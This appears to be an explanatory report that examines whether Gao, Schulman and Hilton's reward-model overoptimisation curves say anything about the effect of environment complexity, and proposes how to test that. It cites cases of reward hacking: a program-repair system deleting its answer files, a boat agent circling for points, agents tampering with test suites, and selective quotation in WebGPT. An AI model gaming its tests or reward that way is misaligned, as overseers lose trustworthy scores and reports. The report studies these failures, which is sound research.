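# What reward-model overoptimisation curves cannot say about environment complexity, and how to test it

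## Background: reward proxies, optimisation and the claim about complex environments

Reward-model overoptimisation occurs when developers push a language model too far towards scoring well on an imperfect measure of quality. At first its answers improve as its scores rise, but past some point the scores keep rising while the answers get worse. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this rise and fall in answer quality and fitted curves to it.

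Some AI safety researchers also hold an older, less precise idea, which this report calls the complexity claim. They expect that, under equal pressure to score well, a system will produce more frequent or more harmful unintended solutions in a rich environment, such as a computer with files and tools, than in a sparse one. People sometimes cite reward-model overoptimisation curves to support this claim.

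### Optimising a language model against a score

A language model assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by reward, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to a system's next actions based on what it observes. A language model that answers prompts is a policy whose actions are pieces of text.

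Developers care about the true reward, meaning how well an answer serves the intended goal, but nobody can compute it directly. Careful human checking comes close but is slow and expensive, so developers optimise a proxy reward, a cheaper and imperfect score. Some proxies are ordinary programs, such as tests that code has to pass. Others are reward models. To build a reward model, developers show people two answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train a network on many such comparisons until it tends to score the preferred answer higher. The network can then score millions of answers that no person has read.

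The simplest way to use the score is best-of-n, which samples n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, without changing the model. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely, over many rounds. When the reward model is trained on human comparisons, this is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

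Both methods shift the distribution of answers away from that of the starting policy, and KL divergence measures how far. To calculate it, we divide each answer's probability under the optimised policy by its probability under the starting policy and take the natural logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms over the optimised policy's answers. It is measured in nats and is zero when the distribution has not changed.

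OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* treats this quantity as the amount of optimisation done, and includes a case that can be worked by hand. Suppose someone draws answers from the original model until one falls in a chosen subset. The KL divergence is then minus the logarithm of the chance that a single draw falls there. If the subset is the top-scoring hundredth of answers, the divergence is −ln(0.01), or about 4.6 nats. Best-of-100 is a slightly weaker filter, since the best of a hundred draws often falls outside the top hundredth. The exact KL divergence for best-of-n is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 3.6 nats for n = 100. Because it grows only logarithmically with n, reaching 10 nats takes about 60,000 samples for every prompt. Reinforcement learning can go further with less computation.

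Optimisation pressure here means how strongly a process selects for high proxy reward. KL divergence is one measure of it, and can also be used to limit it. Standard RLHF, as Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, subtracts a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward, which penalises the policy for moving away from its starting point.

### Goodhart's law and overoptimisation

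A brake is needed because of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. Its familiar wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from Strathern in 1997, according to *Goodhart’s Law*, an academic glossary entry by Parker, Parsons and Azevedo. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the law with an imaginary cleaning robot. In an ordinary office, the amount of bleach the robot uses is a fair guide to how much cleaning it does, but if the robot is rewarded for using bleach, it can earn a high reward by pouring bleach down the drain.

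Reward models fail in a similar way. Early in training, a high score usually indicates a better answer. Strong optimisation then moves the policy towards kinds of output that were rare in the reward model's training data. According to Wang and colleagues, superficial features dominate the score for these outputs. Such features typically include length and an authoritative tone. Overoptimisation begins when true reward starts to fall, not when the proxy first exaggerates an improvement. OpenAI reports that in tasks such as summarisation, reinforcement learning could typically reach about 10 nats before this decline began.

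Reward hacking is a broader term for any case where a system does well on the proxy and badly on the true reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition. That definition doesn't require a language model or a learned score, so the literature on reward hacking covers boats, robots and sorting programs as well as chatbots.

### What an environment is

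An environment consists of what the agent observes, the actions it can take, how the world responds to them (the transitions) and how long an episode lasts. The reinforcement learning formalism also includes the reward, as a signal from the environment. Two tasks for the same language model can differ in all of these parts.

| Part | Single-turn text task | Fifty-step task with a shell and files |
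|---|---|---|
| Observations | One prompt | An instruction, then the output of each command |
| Actions | One written answer | Commands that read, write, delete or run files |
| Transitions | None that matter: the episode ends with the answer | Each command can change the machine, and later commands act on the changed machine |
| Reward | A reward model scores the answer | A program runs tests on whatever files remain |
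| Episode length | One step | Up to fifty steps |

Gao and colleagues used a task like the one in the middle column. The right-hand column describes, for example, an agent that repairs a faulty program. Its trajectory, the full sequence of observations and actions in one episode, might include listing a directory, opening a test file, editing some code and running the tests a dozen times.

In the shell task, unlike the text task, the agent's actions change its environment and the changes persist. The number of possible outputs doesn't distinguish the tasks, since even a single paragraph can be written in too many ways to count. The text-task policy can affect its score only through the words that the reward model reads. The agent in the shell can repair the program, but it may also be able to edit the tests, or find the expected outputs in another directory and copy them.

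### The complexity claim and where it came from

Proponents of the complexity claim argue, roughly, that a richer environment offers more routes to high proxy reward that the designer never intended. These routes make up the environment's exploit surface. They differ from honest solutions, which are the ways the designer has in mind of earning the reward by doing what the task is for. On this view, the exploit surface grows because each new tool, file or physical rule can interact with those already present. The designer can block only the routes that come to mind, and a strong optimiser, which has no information about the designer's intentions beyond the reward itself, settles on whatever earns high reward.

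In an early version of the claim, Amodei and colleagues noted how many fields had reported reward hacking and predicted that it would become more common "as agents and environments increase in complexity". Under the heading "Complicated Systems", they argue by analogy with software that just as longer programs have more bugs, a workable hack becomes more likely as the agent and its available strategies grow more complex. This argument is about the agent, and it extends to environments only if we also assume that richer environments give an agent more strategies. That assumption is plausible, but the argument would apply equally to a sophisticated agent in a simple environment.

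The same paper makes a separate argument about harm that directly concerns the environment. An objective that rewards one thing in a large environment gives no weight to everything else in it. A robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase in its path, and a fuller room has more objects to break. The robot exploits no loophole, since it does move the box. The paper predicts that harmful side effects will tend to proliferate in complex environments.

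Much of the claim's intuitive appeal comes from anecdotes, and many of those come from digital evolution, in which a program mutates and recombines candidate designs and keeps the ones with the highest fitness scores. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018) collects 32 such anecdotes. In one, a system called GenProg was evolving repairs for a faulty program, scoring each candidate by comparing its output with correct answers stored in text files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly received perfect scores, though they were still plainly broken. One candidate had deleted the answer files, and the scoring code gave full marks when it found nothing to compare.

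OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016) describes another widely cited case, an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game awards points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and did not finish the race, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

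Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, collected around 60 such examples and linked them more explicitly to complexity. They argue that as tasks become too complex for anyone to consider every detail, designers are more likely to build in false assumptions, most of them unconscious. A very good algorithm may then find an intricate unintended solution that a poorer one would miss. They also discuss the assumption that the agent cannot interfere with the specification itself, which holds in a sandboxed simulator but fails in the real world. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) calls such interference reward tampering.

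The anecdotes do support the point that designers cannot list every exploit in advance. An evolutionary algorithm playing the Atari game Q\*bert found a sequence of moves that made the platforms blink and the score climb rapidly, raising the best known score from around 24,000 to nearly a million. According to Lehman and colleagues, the game's original developers had not known of the bug, even though people had played the game for decades.

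The collections are weak evidence, though, that exploits increase with complexity. Lehman and colleagues asked for surprising stories, so their sample leaves out the runs in which nothing odd happened and gives no exploit rate to compare across environments. Q\*bert and CoastRunners are also small, closed worlds by current standards. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) observes that reward functions learned from human feedback can lead to reward hacking even in simple environments.

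### Reasons to expect the opposite

Exploits may be harder to find in a larger environment. An optimiser can use an exploit only if its search reaches it, and it is far less likely to reach one that takes six particular actions in a row than one that takes two. Amodei and colleagues also note that an agent may need to be quite sophisticated to hack its reward in a dangerous way, and suggest this as a possible reason the problem had received so little study. At equal optimisation pressure, an optimiser could therefore find fewer exploits in a richer environment even if that environment contains more of them.

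Adding detail to an environment can also close loopholes. One simulator that Lehman and colleagues describe saved computation by using coarse time steps for creatures with few cells. Evolution produced tiny creatures that sank into the ground between steps, and the physics engine's correction pushed them along. Part of the fix was to simulate contact with the ground more carefully, which made the simulated world richer in one sense.

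A richer environment may also have more honest solutions, including some that no designer had thought of. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved small wheeled robots to drive towards a light, expecting a well-known design that steers by balancing two sensors. Many of the robots spun their way to the light instead. The spinning solutions occupied a far larger region of the search space than the expected design and were more robust to differences between robots. Krakovna and colleagues give another example of a good surprise, the Go program AlphaGo's Move 37, which surprised human experts and proved pivotal in its second game against Lee Sedol. They place such solutions on a spectrum with the undesirable ones and say there is no objective way to tell them apart.

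Even if someone could count the exploits in an environment, the count would not settle the claim about complex environments. What an optimiser finds depends on how easily it can reach the exploits compared with the intended solutions, and adding to an environment can make the exploits relatively easier or harder to reach.

### Why people reach for the curves

The argument so far consists of plausible reasoning on both sides and many anecdotes, so people who hold the complexity claim may look for measurements, which Gao and colleagues provide. They replaced human judges with a gold reward model, a large fixed model whose scores stand in for true reward, and trained smaller proxy reward models on its judgements. Because the gold model could score as many answers as they liked, they could track its scores throughout optimisation, which would be prohibitively expensive with human judges.

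The results were unusually regular. Simple formulas in the KL divergence fitted the gold scores, and their coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the proxy reward model. The formula for best-of-n also successfully predicted new results, which is rare for findings about reward hacking. It was proposed using data only up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and still held when the experiment was extended to n = 60,000, about 10 nats.

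The curves also match a part of the complexity claim that anecdotes leave vague, namely that searching harder against a flawed score eventually does damage. The paper uses general reinforcement learning terms, which makes it easy to carry the result over to other settings. A prompt and its answer make up an "environment" and the sampled answers are "trajectories", words a researcher would also use for a robot or an agent in a shell.

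The 2026 survey by Wang and colleagues shows how the step comes about, because it uses optimisation pressure to explain behaviour both in the text task that Gao and colleagues studied and in environments full of tools. It cites their 2022 results for the search pressure that drives policies into a proxy's blind spots. It then describes an escalation as the pressure intensifies, from padded and flattering answers to agents tampering with test suites, programming interfaces and observation channels.

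## What Gao, Schulman and Hilton varied and what they held fixed

Gao and colleagues took their task from InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI trained with human feedback to follow instructions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) call this task a bandit environment, the reinforcement learning term for a task where each episode contains a single choice, here the response to a prompt.

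The prompts vary in subject and use, but the form of the interaction never changes. Most of the prompts came from customers trying out OpenAI's models on its website. When contractors sorted a set of them by use, about 46 percent were requests to generate text, such as a story, 12 percent were open questions and 11 percent were requests for ideas. The rest included chat, rewriting and summarising.

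### A reward model in place of human judges

The starting policies were GPT-3 models fine-tuned on answers written by people. Nearly all the experiments used a policy with 1.2 billion parameters. The gold reward model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT.

To produce training data, the policy wrote pairs of answers to the same prompt. The gold model scored both, and the researchers marked the higher-scoring one as preferred. They made 100,000 comparisons and held back a tenth for testing. They trained proxy reward models ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the remaining 90,000. They also trained two smaller models but left them out because they picked the preferred answer barely more often than chance.

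Reward-model scores have no natural zero, so the researchers shifted them so that the starting policy averaged 0, and rescaled the gold scores to have a variance of 1. A gold score of 1 is therefore one standard deviation above the starting policy's average.

The paper lists answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", each selected by best-of-n with a 12-million-parameter proxy. At n = 10 the selected answer was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. At n = 100 it was a muddled sentence about tornadoes, which scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold model. At n = 30,000 it was a sentence about potholes, which scored 0.95 on the proxy and 0.55 on the gold model. On a single prompt, the gold score varies erratically with n, and the curves are smooth only because they average over many prompts.

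The gold model also scored the pothole above the sponge, even though the sponge is the right answer. The experiment measures how far a proxy departs from the gold model, but not how far the gold model departs from what people actually want. In the 2023 version of the paper, Gao and colleagues add that the method can give only a lower bound on overoptimisation, and that they expect the underestimate to grow as the proxy approaches the gold model in size. A likely reason is that similar reward models make similar mistakes. If the proxy and the gold model overrate the same bad answer, the gold score doesn't fall when the policy learns to produce it.

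### Measuring how far the policy has moved

Gao, Schulman and Hilton optimised the policy with best-of-n and with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that makes many small updates to the policy and discourages any one update from going too far. To place both methods on the same axis, they used the KL divergence between the optimised and starting policies.

For best-of-n they calculated it from n alone, with the formula quoted in the background section. It takes only a few steps to derive. Describe each answer by its rank u, the fraction of the starting policy's answers that score below it on the proxy. For a single random draw, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so its probability density is 1. The best of n draws has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, which piles up near 1 as n grows. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two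 densities, and that logarithm is ln n + (n − 1) ln u. For the best of n draws, ln u averages −1/n, which gives

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

At n = 1,000 this comes to about 5.9 nats, and at n = 60,000 to about 10.0.

Gao and colleagues took the formula from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). Later work showed that it is in general an upper bound on the KL divergence, because the derivation above assumes that no two draws tie, and a language model can write the same answer twice. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model with just two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-n can do no more than pick the better output every time, so the true KL divergence never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.7 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

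Beirami and colleagues also prove that the formula is close to exact when n² times the probability of the likeliest answer is much smaller than 1. At n = 60,000, the likeliest answer must therefore have a probability far below one in four billion. Answers several sentences long will usually meet this condition, but a short answer such as "A sponge" very probably doesn't. For prompts with short answers, the best-of-n curves may therefore be stretched to the right at high n. The gold scores at each n are unaffected, because the formula only converts n into a position on the horizontal axis.

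The fitted curves use d, the square root of the KL divergence, as their measure of distance. KL divergence behaves like a squared distance for small changes. For instance, if a bell curve shifts sideways by s standard deviations, the KL divergence is s²/2, so its square root is proportional to s.

### The two formulas and their peaks

Let R be the average gold score. For best-of-n, the researchers found that

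R(d) = d(α − βd),

and for reinforcement learning that

R(d) = d(α − β ln d).

The constants α and β depend on the method and the reward model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found both formulas by trying candidates on the data rather than deriving them from a theory. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so they think it probably fails close to the starting policy. They tried replacing ln d with ln(1 + d), which removes that problem, but the resulting formula extrapolated substantially worse.

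The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero. This happens at d = α/2β, where the curve's height is α²/4β. (A figure caption in the paper mistakenly gives α/2β, the distance, as the maximum score.) The gold score returns to its starting value at d = α/β, which is twice the distance to the peak and so four times the KL divergence.

For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β ln d − β, which reaches zero at d = exp(α/β − 1). At this peak, the gold score is β times the distance d. The score returns to its starting value at e ≈ 2.7 times the peak distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. Relative to its peak distance, the reinforcement learning curve therefore falls more slowly than the best-of-n curve.

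The position and height of the best-of-n peak depend heavily on β. If, for illustration, α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score peaks at 1.25, where d = 2.5 (6.25 nats). Halving β to 0.1 moves the peak to d = 5 (25 nats) and doubles the gold score there to 2.5. Reaching 25 nats would take roughly 200 billion samples per prompt, so nobody would see the decline with a β that small.

### What α and β stand for

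In the best-of-n formula, α is the rate at which gold score initially rises with distance, and β sets how quickly that rise slows and reverses. In the reinforcement learning formula, α is the average gain per unit of distance at d = 1, since ln 1 = 0. β controls how fast that average shrinks as d increases.

A simple model explains why quality should at first rise in proportion to d. In this model, answer quality follows a bell curve and the scorer is perfect. When n is large, the best of n answers is about √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the average, and the KL divergence is roughly ln n. Since d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain is close to √2 times d. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) prove that under a bell-curve assumption no method of choosing answers can beat this rate.

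Optimising against an imperfect scorer improves true quality less than optimising against a perfect one. Gao and colleagues explain this shortfall using Manheim and Garrabrant's taxonomy of Goodhart's law. In one category, regressional Goodhart, the proxy score equals true quality plus random noise, so optimisation selects partly for high noise. If quality and noise both follow bell curves, the share of the proxy's gain that reflects true quality equals the variance of quality divided by the total variance, or half when the two variances are equal.

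Noise of this kind makes the proxy exaggerate every improvement, but it can't make quality fall, because the true gain is a fixed fraction of the proxy's gain and grows with it. The gold scores did fall, so noise can't be the only cause. Gao, Schulman and Hilton attribute the fall mainly to what the taxonomy calls extremal Goodhart, the drift into unfamiliar kinds of answers that the proxy misjudges. They attribute most of β to this effect, and the gap between α and the slope of the proxy score to noise.

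A further category, adversarial Goodhart, covers policies that actively manipulate the proxy. Gao, Schulman and Hilton did not expect to see it because they considered their models too weak, and they warn that the curves might not hold for models capable of it.

### The size of the reward model and its training data

Varying proxy size produced the cleanest results. With the policy at 1.2 billion parameters and the data at 90,000 comparisons, both best-of-n constants changed smoothly and roughly logarithmically with proxy size. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted every proxy size, and only β changed. It fell as the proxy grew, so larger proxies allowed more optimisation before quality declined. Gao, Schulman and Hilton could use these trends to predict the peak gold score for a given proxy size. The proxy's own scores kept climbing, and no formula they tried fitted them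 well.

Training on more comparisons also gave higher gold scores and less overoptimisation, though the effect on α and β was less regular. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. To check whether these proxies needed longer training, the researchers trained on the same 2,000 comparisons four times instead of once. This reduced the loss on held-out comparisons only from 0.686 to 0.684, and guessing would give 0.693. Training once on 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655.

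Gao, Schulman and Hilton also suspected that two proxies with the same held-out error would be equally robust to optimisation, regardless of how much model size or data each had needed to reach that error. They found only weak evidence for this. If it were true, a developer could judge how far to optimise against a reward model from its test error alone.

Aouad and colleagues later studied the role of data again, using newer models and a larger gold reward model with 70 billion parameters. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and used best-of-n, with n up to 8,192, to find the highest gold score each proxy could reach. That peak rose very slowly, in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the plain logarithm fitted almost equally well, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth. The finding held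 when they added noise that changed about a third of the preference labels. As in the 2022 experiment, each prompt called for a single response.

### The size of the policy

To test whether a larger policy finds a proxy's weaknesses faster, Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, both optimised against the same 12-million-parameter proxy. The larger policy started with better answers and gained less from optimisation, but the gold scores of both policies peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy and gold scores, which Gao and colleagues treat as a sign of how far a policy is exploiting the proxy, was also almost the same. A second comparison, against a 3-billion-parameter proxy, gave similar results.

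This is weak evidence against the idea that a more capable system will exploit a flawed score more heavily, at least in this task. It comes from only two policy sizes, both small by today's standards. Each policy could only write one answer, so the larger one had little room to use any extra skill at planning.

### Reinforcement learning, best-of-n and the KL penalty

The gold score rose and then fell at much larger KL divergences under reinforcement learning than under best-of-n. Best-of-n stays close to the starting policy because it can only choose among answers that policy already produces. In reinforcement learning each update builds on the last, and without a KL penalty the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of updates. The correction by Beirami and colleagues implies that the gap between the two methods may be even larger, because the formula can overstate the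 KL divergence for best-of-n.

The two methods look much more alike when gold score is plotted against proxy score. Reinforcement learning at first needs a larger rise in proxy score for the same improvement in gold score, but it reaches a higher peak gold score.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton therefore advise against using KL divergence to compare how much different methods optimise. A policy can change its wording in ways that affect neither score, which adds KL divergence without adding any selection for reward. A small, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour substantially while adding little KL divergence. This matters for the complexity claim because that claim compares environments at equal optimisation pressure. Even in this one task, equal KL divergence meant equal pressure only when the method stayed the same, and tasks with many steps bring further difficulties.

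Most of the reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty. Gao, Schulman and Hilton varied the penalty in one set of runs, with a policy and proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each, and found that it worked like early stopping. Penalised runs followed the same curve of gold score against KL divergence as unpenalised ones, but settled at a lower KL divergence. At a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score without measurably improving the gold score. They caution that this result may be particularly sensitive to their training settings, most of which they left at the defaults.

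Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that the reinforcement learning formula also describes methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model. Using GPT-4's preferences as a stand-in for the gold score, they reported that the formula had half the typical error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. The optimisers were different, but the outputs were again text.

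### A frozen reward model

The proxy stayed frozen in every run while the policy changed. In practice, developers can collect new comparisons on the current policy's answers and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate how much this would help. If a developer covers the distance d in k equal stages, retraining before each one, and α and β stay constant, the final gold score is βd ln k higher than it would be without retraining. Four stages would add about 1.4βd. Retraining offsets some of the decline governed by β but does not change the effect of α. They did not test this prediction, and they expect it to fail once the stages become short enough.

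### Every variable in the experiment

The table below assigns each setting to the policy, the scorer, the optimiser or the environment. The environment rows describe the task behind all the fitted curves, though Gao, Schulman and Hilton also mention visually similar results in one other environment. The 256 timesteps per rollout in their training settings are presumably tokens, the word fragments that a language model writes one at a time, rather than separate exchanges with the environment, because the policy receives nothing new from outside until its answer is complete.

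| Variable | Values tested | Belongs to |
|---|---|---|
| Policy size | 1.2 billion parameters; 6 billion in the policy-size comparison | Policy |
| Starting point | GPT-3 models fine-tuned on human demonstrations | Policy |
| Gold reward model | One model, 6 billion parameters | Scorer |
| Proxy reward model size | 3 million to 3 billion parameters | Scorer |
| Comparisons used to train the proxy | From under 2,000 to 90,000 | Scorer |
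| Passes over the comparisons | One; four in a side test | Scorer |
| Preference labels | Always the answer with the higher gold score | Scorer |
| Retraining of the proxy during optimisation | None | Scorer |
| Method | Best-of-n and PPO | Optimiser |
| Number of samples, n | 1 to 1,000; up to 60,000 in the validation test | Optimiser |
| KL penalty | Zero; several values in one set of runs | Optimiser |
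| Other PPO settings | One set, mostly defaults | Optimiser |
| Source of prompts | InstructGPT instructions | Environment |
| Turns per episode | One prompt and one response | Environment |
| Tools | None | Environment |
| State that the policy's actions can change | None | Environment |
| Feedback from the world before the final score | None | Environment |

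## Why the curves leave the effect of the environment open

Researchers usually move from these curves to the complexity claim in a single sentence. Aouad and colleagues write in introducing their 2026 study that, with long-running agents, "one only expects such a problem to be exacerbated", and they cite a theoretical model in support. Wang and colleagues warn that a shortcut that looks harmless in a controlled test can grow into a massive failure when a model handles complex real-world tasks. Both expectations may be right, but the 2022 data are not evidence for or against them, because every fitted curve comes from the same environment.

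### The argument, premise by premise

Written out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. The harder a system optimises an imperfect proxy, the more it overoptimises.
2. Richer environments allow more optimisation pressure, or contain more exploits.
3. Therefore richer environments are riskier.

The curves are good evidence for premise 1, but the premise holds only for a system that has passed the peak. Before the peak, more pressure makes the answers better.

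Premise 2 combines two ideas. One is that richer environments allow more pressure, perhaps because developers train agents for longer in them. In that case, any extra damage comes from the pressure, and the same pressure in a sparse environment might do just as much. The complexity claim compares environments at equal pressure, so this idea is irrelevant to it. The extra pressure also might not do any damage, because the peak may occur at higher pressure in the richer environment.

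Suppose instead that richer environments contain more exploits that an optimiser can reach. True reward would then follow a different curve in each environment, with different constants. Gao and colleagues leave room for this when they introduce α and β as parameters that "may depend on" the size of the proxy reward model, the size of its dataset, "and so on". We can make the dependence on the environment explicit by calling the environment e and writing the best-of-n formula as

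R(d, e) = d(α(e) − β(e)d).

Gao and colleagues estimated α and β for one value of e. Their measurements are equally consistent with β rising or falling as complexity increases, so in statistical terms the data do not identify the effect. More data at the same value of e wouldn't help. The extension to 60,000 samples tested the formula further along the same curve, but gave no information about how the curve changes with e.

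### An invented example

The numbers in this table are invented. The first row represents a text task with measured values of α = 1 and β = 0.15. The other three rows show possible results for a richer environment.

| Environment | α | β | Peak gold score | d at the peak | KL at the peak | Gold score at d = 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text task | 1 | 0.15 | 1.67 | 3.3 | 11 nats | 1.67 |
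| Richer, β doubles | 1 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 1.7 | 2.8 nats | 0 |
| Richer, β halves | 1 | 0.075 | 3.33 | 6.7 | 44 nats | 2.50 |
| Richer, α and β both rise | 1.5 | 0.30 | 1.88 | 2.5 | 6.3 nats | 1.67 |

β might double if each new file or tool opened an easy route to proxy reward. At 11 nats, where the text task reaches its best result, all the improvement would already be gone. β might instead halve if the added detail made exploits harder to reach. The same 11 nats would then leave the policy well short of its peak, and a developer could apply four times as much KL divergence before quality began to fall. The text-task data fit both worlds equally well, because they cover only the first row.

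In the last row, the richer environment also offers more honest solutions, so quality rises faster at first. Overoptimisation begins sooner than in the text task, but the best achievable score is higher. Which environment looks riskier depends on where the developer stops optimising. A comparison at 11 nats alone would show identical gold scores, although the text task has just reached its peak and the richer environment's score is already falling.

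All three possibilities also assume that the same formula still applies. In an environment with one very profitable exploit, such as deleting the tests, true reward might hold steady and then collapse when the policy finds the exploit, a pattern that no choice of α and β would describe well.

To infer how the environment's complexity affects overoptimisation, we'd need either a proxy for that complexity that varied in the existing experiments or results from a different environment.

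### Policy size as a stand-in for complexity

A larger policy is in one sense a more complex system, and Amodei and colleagues' argument about complicated systems was at least as much about the agent as about its environment. But if policy size were a fair stand-in for complexity, Gao and colleagues' result would count against the complexity claim, because their larger policy overoptimised no more than their smaller one.

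The researchers had expected the larger policy to peak much earlier or to use each training step more efficiently, but it moved less far from its starting point than the smaller policy did in the same number of steps. They suggest that RLHF may behave like Bayesian inference, with the starting policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence. Under this hypothesis, a larger policy is only a more accurate model of how people write answers, so optimisation against the proxy affects both policies in much the same way.

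Other training methods give a different pattern. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov and colleagues found that their smallest model (1 billion parameters) began to overoptimise almost immediately, while their largest (6.9 billion) was less prone to it. In these methods, the policy is also its own implicit reward model, so a larger policy means a larger reward model. The pattern may therefore have the same cause as Gao and colleagues' finding that larger proxy reward models allow more optimisation before quality declines.

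We can't infer the effect of changing the environment from either result. Policy size may matter far more in an environment that rewards planning, but we'd have to vary the environment to find out.

### Varied prompts as a stand-in for rich environments

InstructGPT's prompts cover many subjects and uses, and Aouad and colleagues drew theirs from a collection that includes code and mathematics, but curves averaged over such varied requests do not necessarily cover complex environments.

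Varying the prompt changes what the policy first observes, but it doesn't add actions, let the policy's actions change the environment, or lengthen the episode. The policy writes some text and a reward model scores it, whether the prompt asks for a poem or for a sorting program, which may look closer to an agent's work but never has to run.

Averaging also removes the comparison needed to test the complexity claim. Gao and colleagues fitted their curves to gold scores averaged over many prompts, not to separate groups of simple and complicated requests. Someone could split the prompts and estimate α and β for each group, but the result would be hard to interpret. A reward model is likely to be more accurate on some kinds of request than others, if only because its training data included more comparisons of those kinds. A higher β for coding prompts might show only that the reward model was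 trained on too few coding comparisons.

### Replications with other training methods

Several groups have since found similar curves, which could suggest that the pattern holds everywhere. Rafailov and colleagues changed much of the original experiment, so their study is a useful test of this idea. They trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts, using Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), IPO and SLiC. Each method adjusts the policy to favour the preferred answer over the rejected one in every comparison, and each has a setting that controls how far the policy may drift from its starting point. They tried seven values of that setting, and GPT-4 judged how often the resulting summaries beat those in the dataset.

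With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. The policies with the most freedom to drift did best after only a quarter of the training data, then got worse. The trends were similar with Gemma 2, a model from another family, and with a dataset about helpful and harmless answers.

The details were less stable than the overall pattern. The largest model showed little or no overoptimisation under IPO. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted the win rates well, but so did a quadratic curve in d, which is the shape of their best-of-n formula, so the data show a rise and fall but don't establish which formula describes it. Gao and colleagues had also suspected that a reward model's held-out error would predict how well it withstands optimisation. Rafailov and colleagues tested a related question, whether a model's accuracy as an implicit reward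 model predicted the quality of its summaries. They found little or no relationship for DPO and SLiC, and a weak one for IPO that disappeared when they compared models of the same size. If details like these can change when the environment stays the same, we have little reason to assume that α and β would stay the same in a different environment.

One experiment in the study does involve a sequence of steps. The researchers built a small decision tree in which a policy chooses among three actions at each point, and each action leads to a fixed next point. The tree imitates a language model writing one token after another, so an action only extends the path. To study where probability goes during training, the researchers trained policies on a single comparison between two paths. All three methods came to assign substantial probability to paths that the data did not contain. The researchers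 did not use the tree to measure how true reward changes with KL divergence.

Aouad and colleagues' replication also used only single responses to the opening prompts of conversations. Together, these studies make it much more likely that the rise and fall is a general feature of single-response text tasks. In the invented table, they would add measurements to the first row.

### The WebGPT footnote

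The most direct evidence from another environment is one sentence in a footnote, where Gao and colleagues write that they "observed visually similar results on the WebGPT environment". WebGPT was an OpenAI project that trained GPT-3 models to answer questions using a text-based web browser. Gao's coauthors, Schulman and Hilton, had both worked on it, so they knew the environment well.

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes a much richer task than InstructGPT's. At each step the model reads a summary of the current page and issues a command, such as searching, following a link, scrolling, or quoting a passage as a reference. It can take up to 100 of these actions before it writes its answer. Finding the 2022 curves in this task would show that they can hold when a model uses tools over many steps.

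WebGPT's proxy reward was narrower than the task. The reward model gave each episode one score at the end, based on the question, the final answer and the quoted references. Its input did not include which pages the policy had visited or skipped. Nakano and colleagues also noticed that the writing phase explained slightly more of the variation in scores than the browsing phase did, even though it took far fewer steps. To train more efficiently, they followed each full episode with 15 more in which the policy only wrote a new answer from the same references. The policy was therefore doing something very close to the single-turn text task in 15 of every 16 reinforcement learning episodes.

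Nakano and colleagues also closed off some obvious exploits in advance. To stop the model from copying existing answers, the browser removed search results from Reddit and Quora and blocked pages that shared ten consecutive words with the question or its reference answer. The model could send search queries and follow links but could not fill in forms. With forms, the researchers explain, a model could edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference for itself, and reinforcement learning would probably strengthen that behaviour if the model ever stumbled on it. Selective quotation was still possible, because the training rewarded references that human judges would find convincing, whether or not they fairly represented the evidence. The researchers saw early signs of this. WebGPT had many more steps than the text task, but its designers had deliberately kept its exploit surface small.

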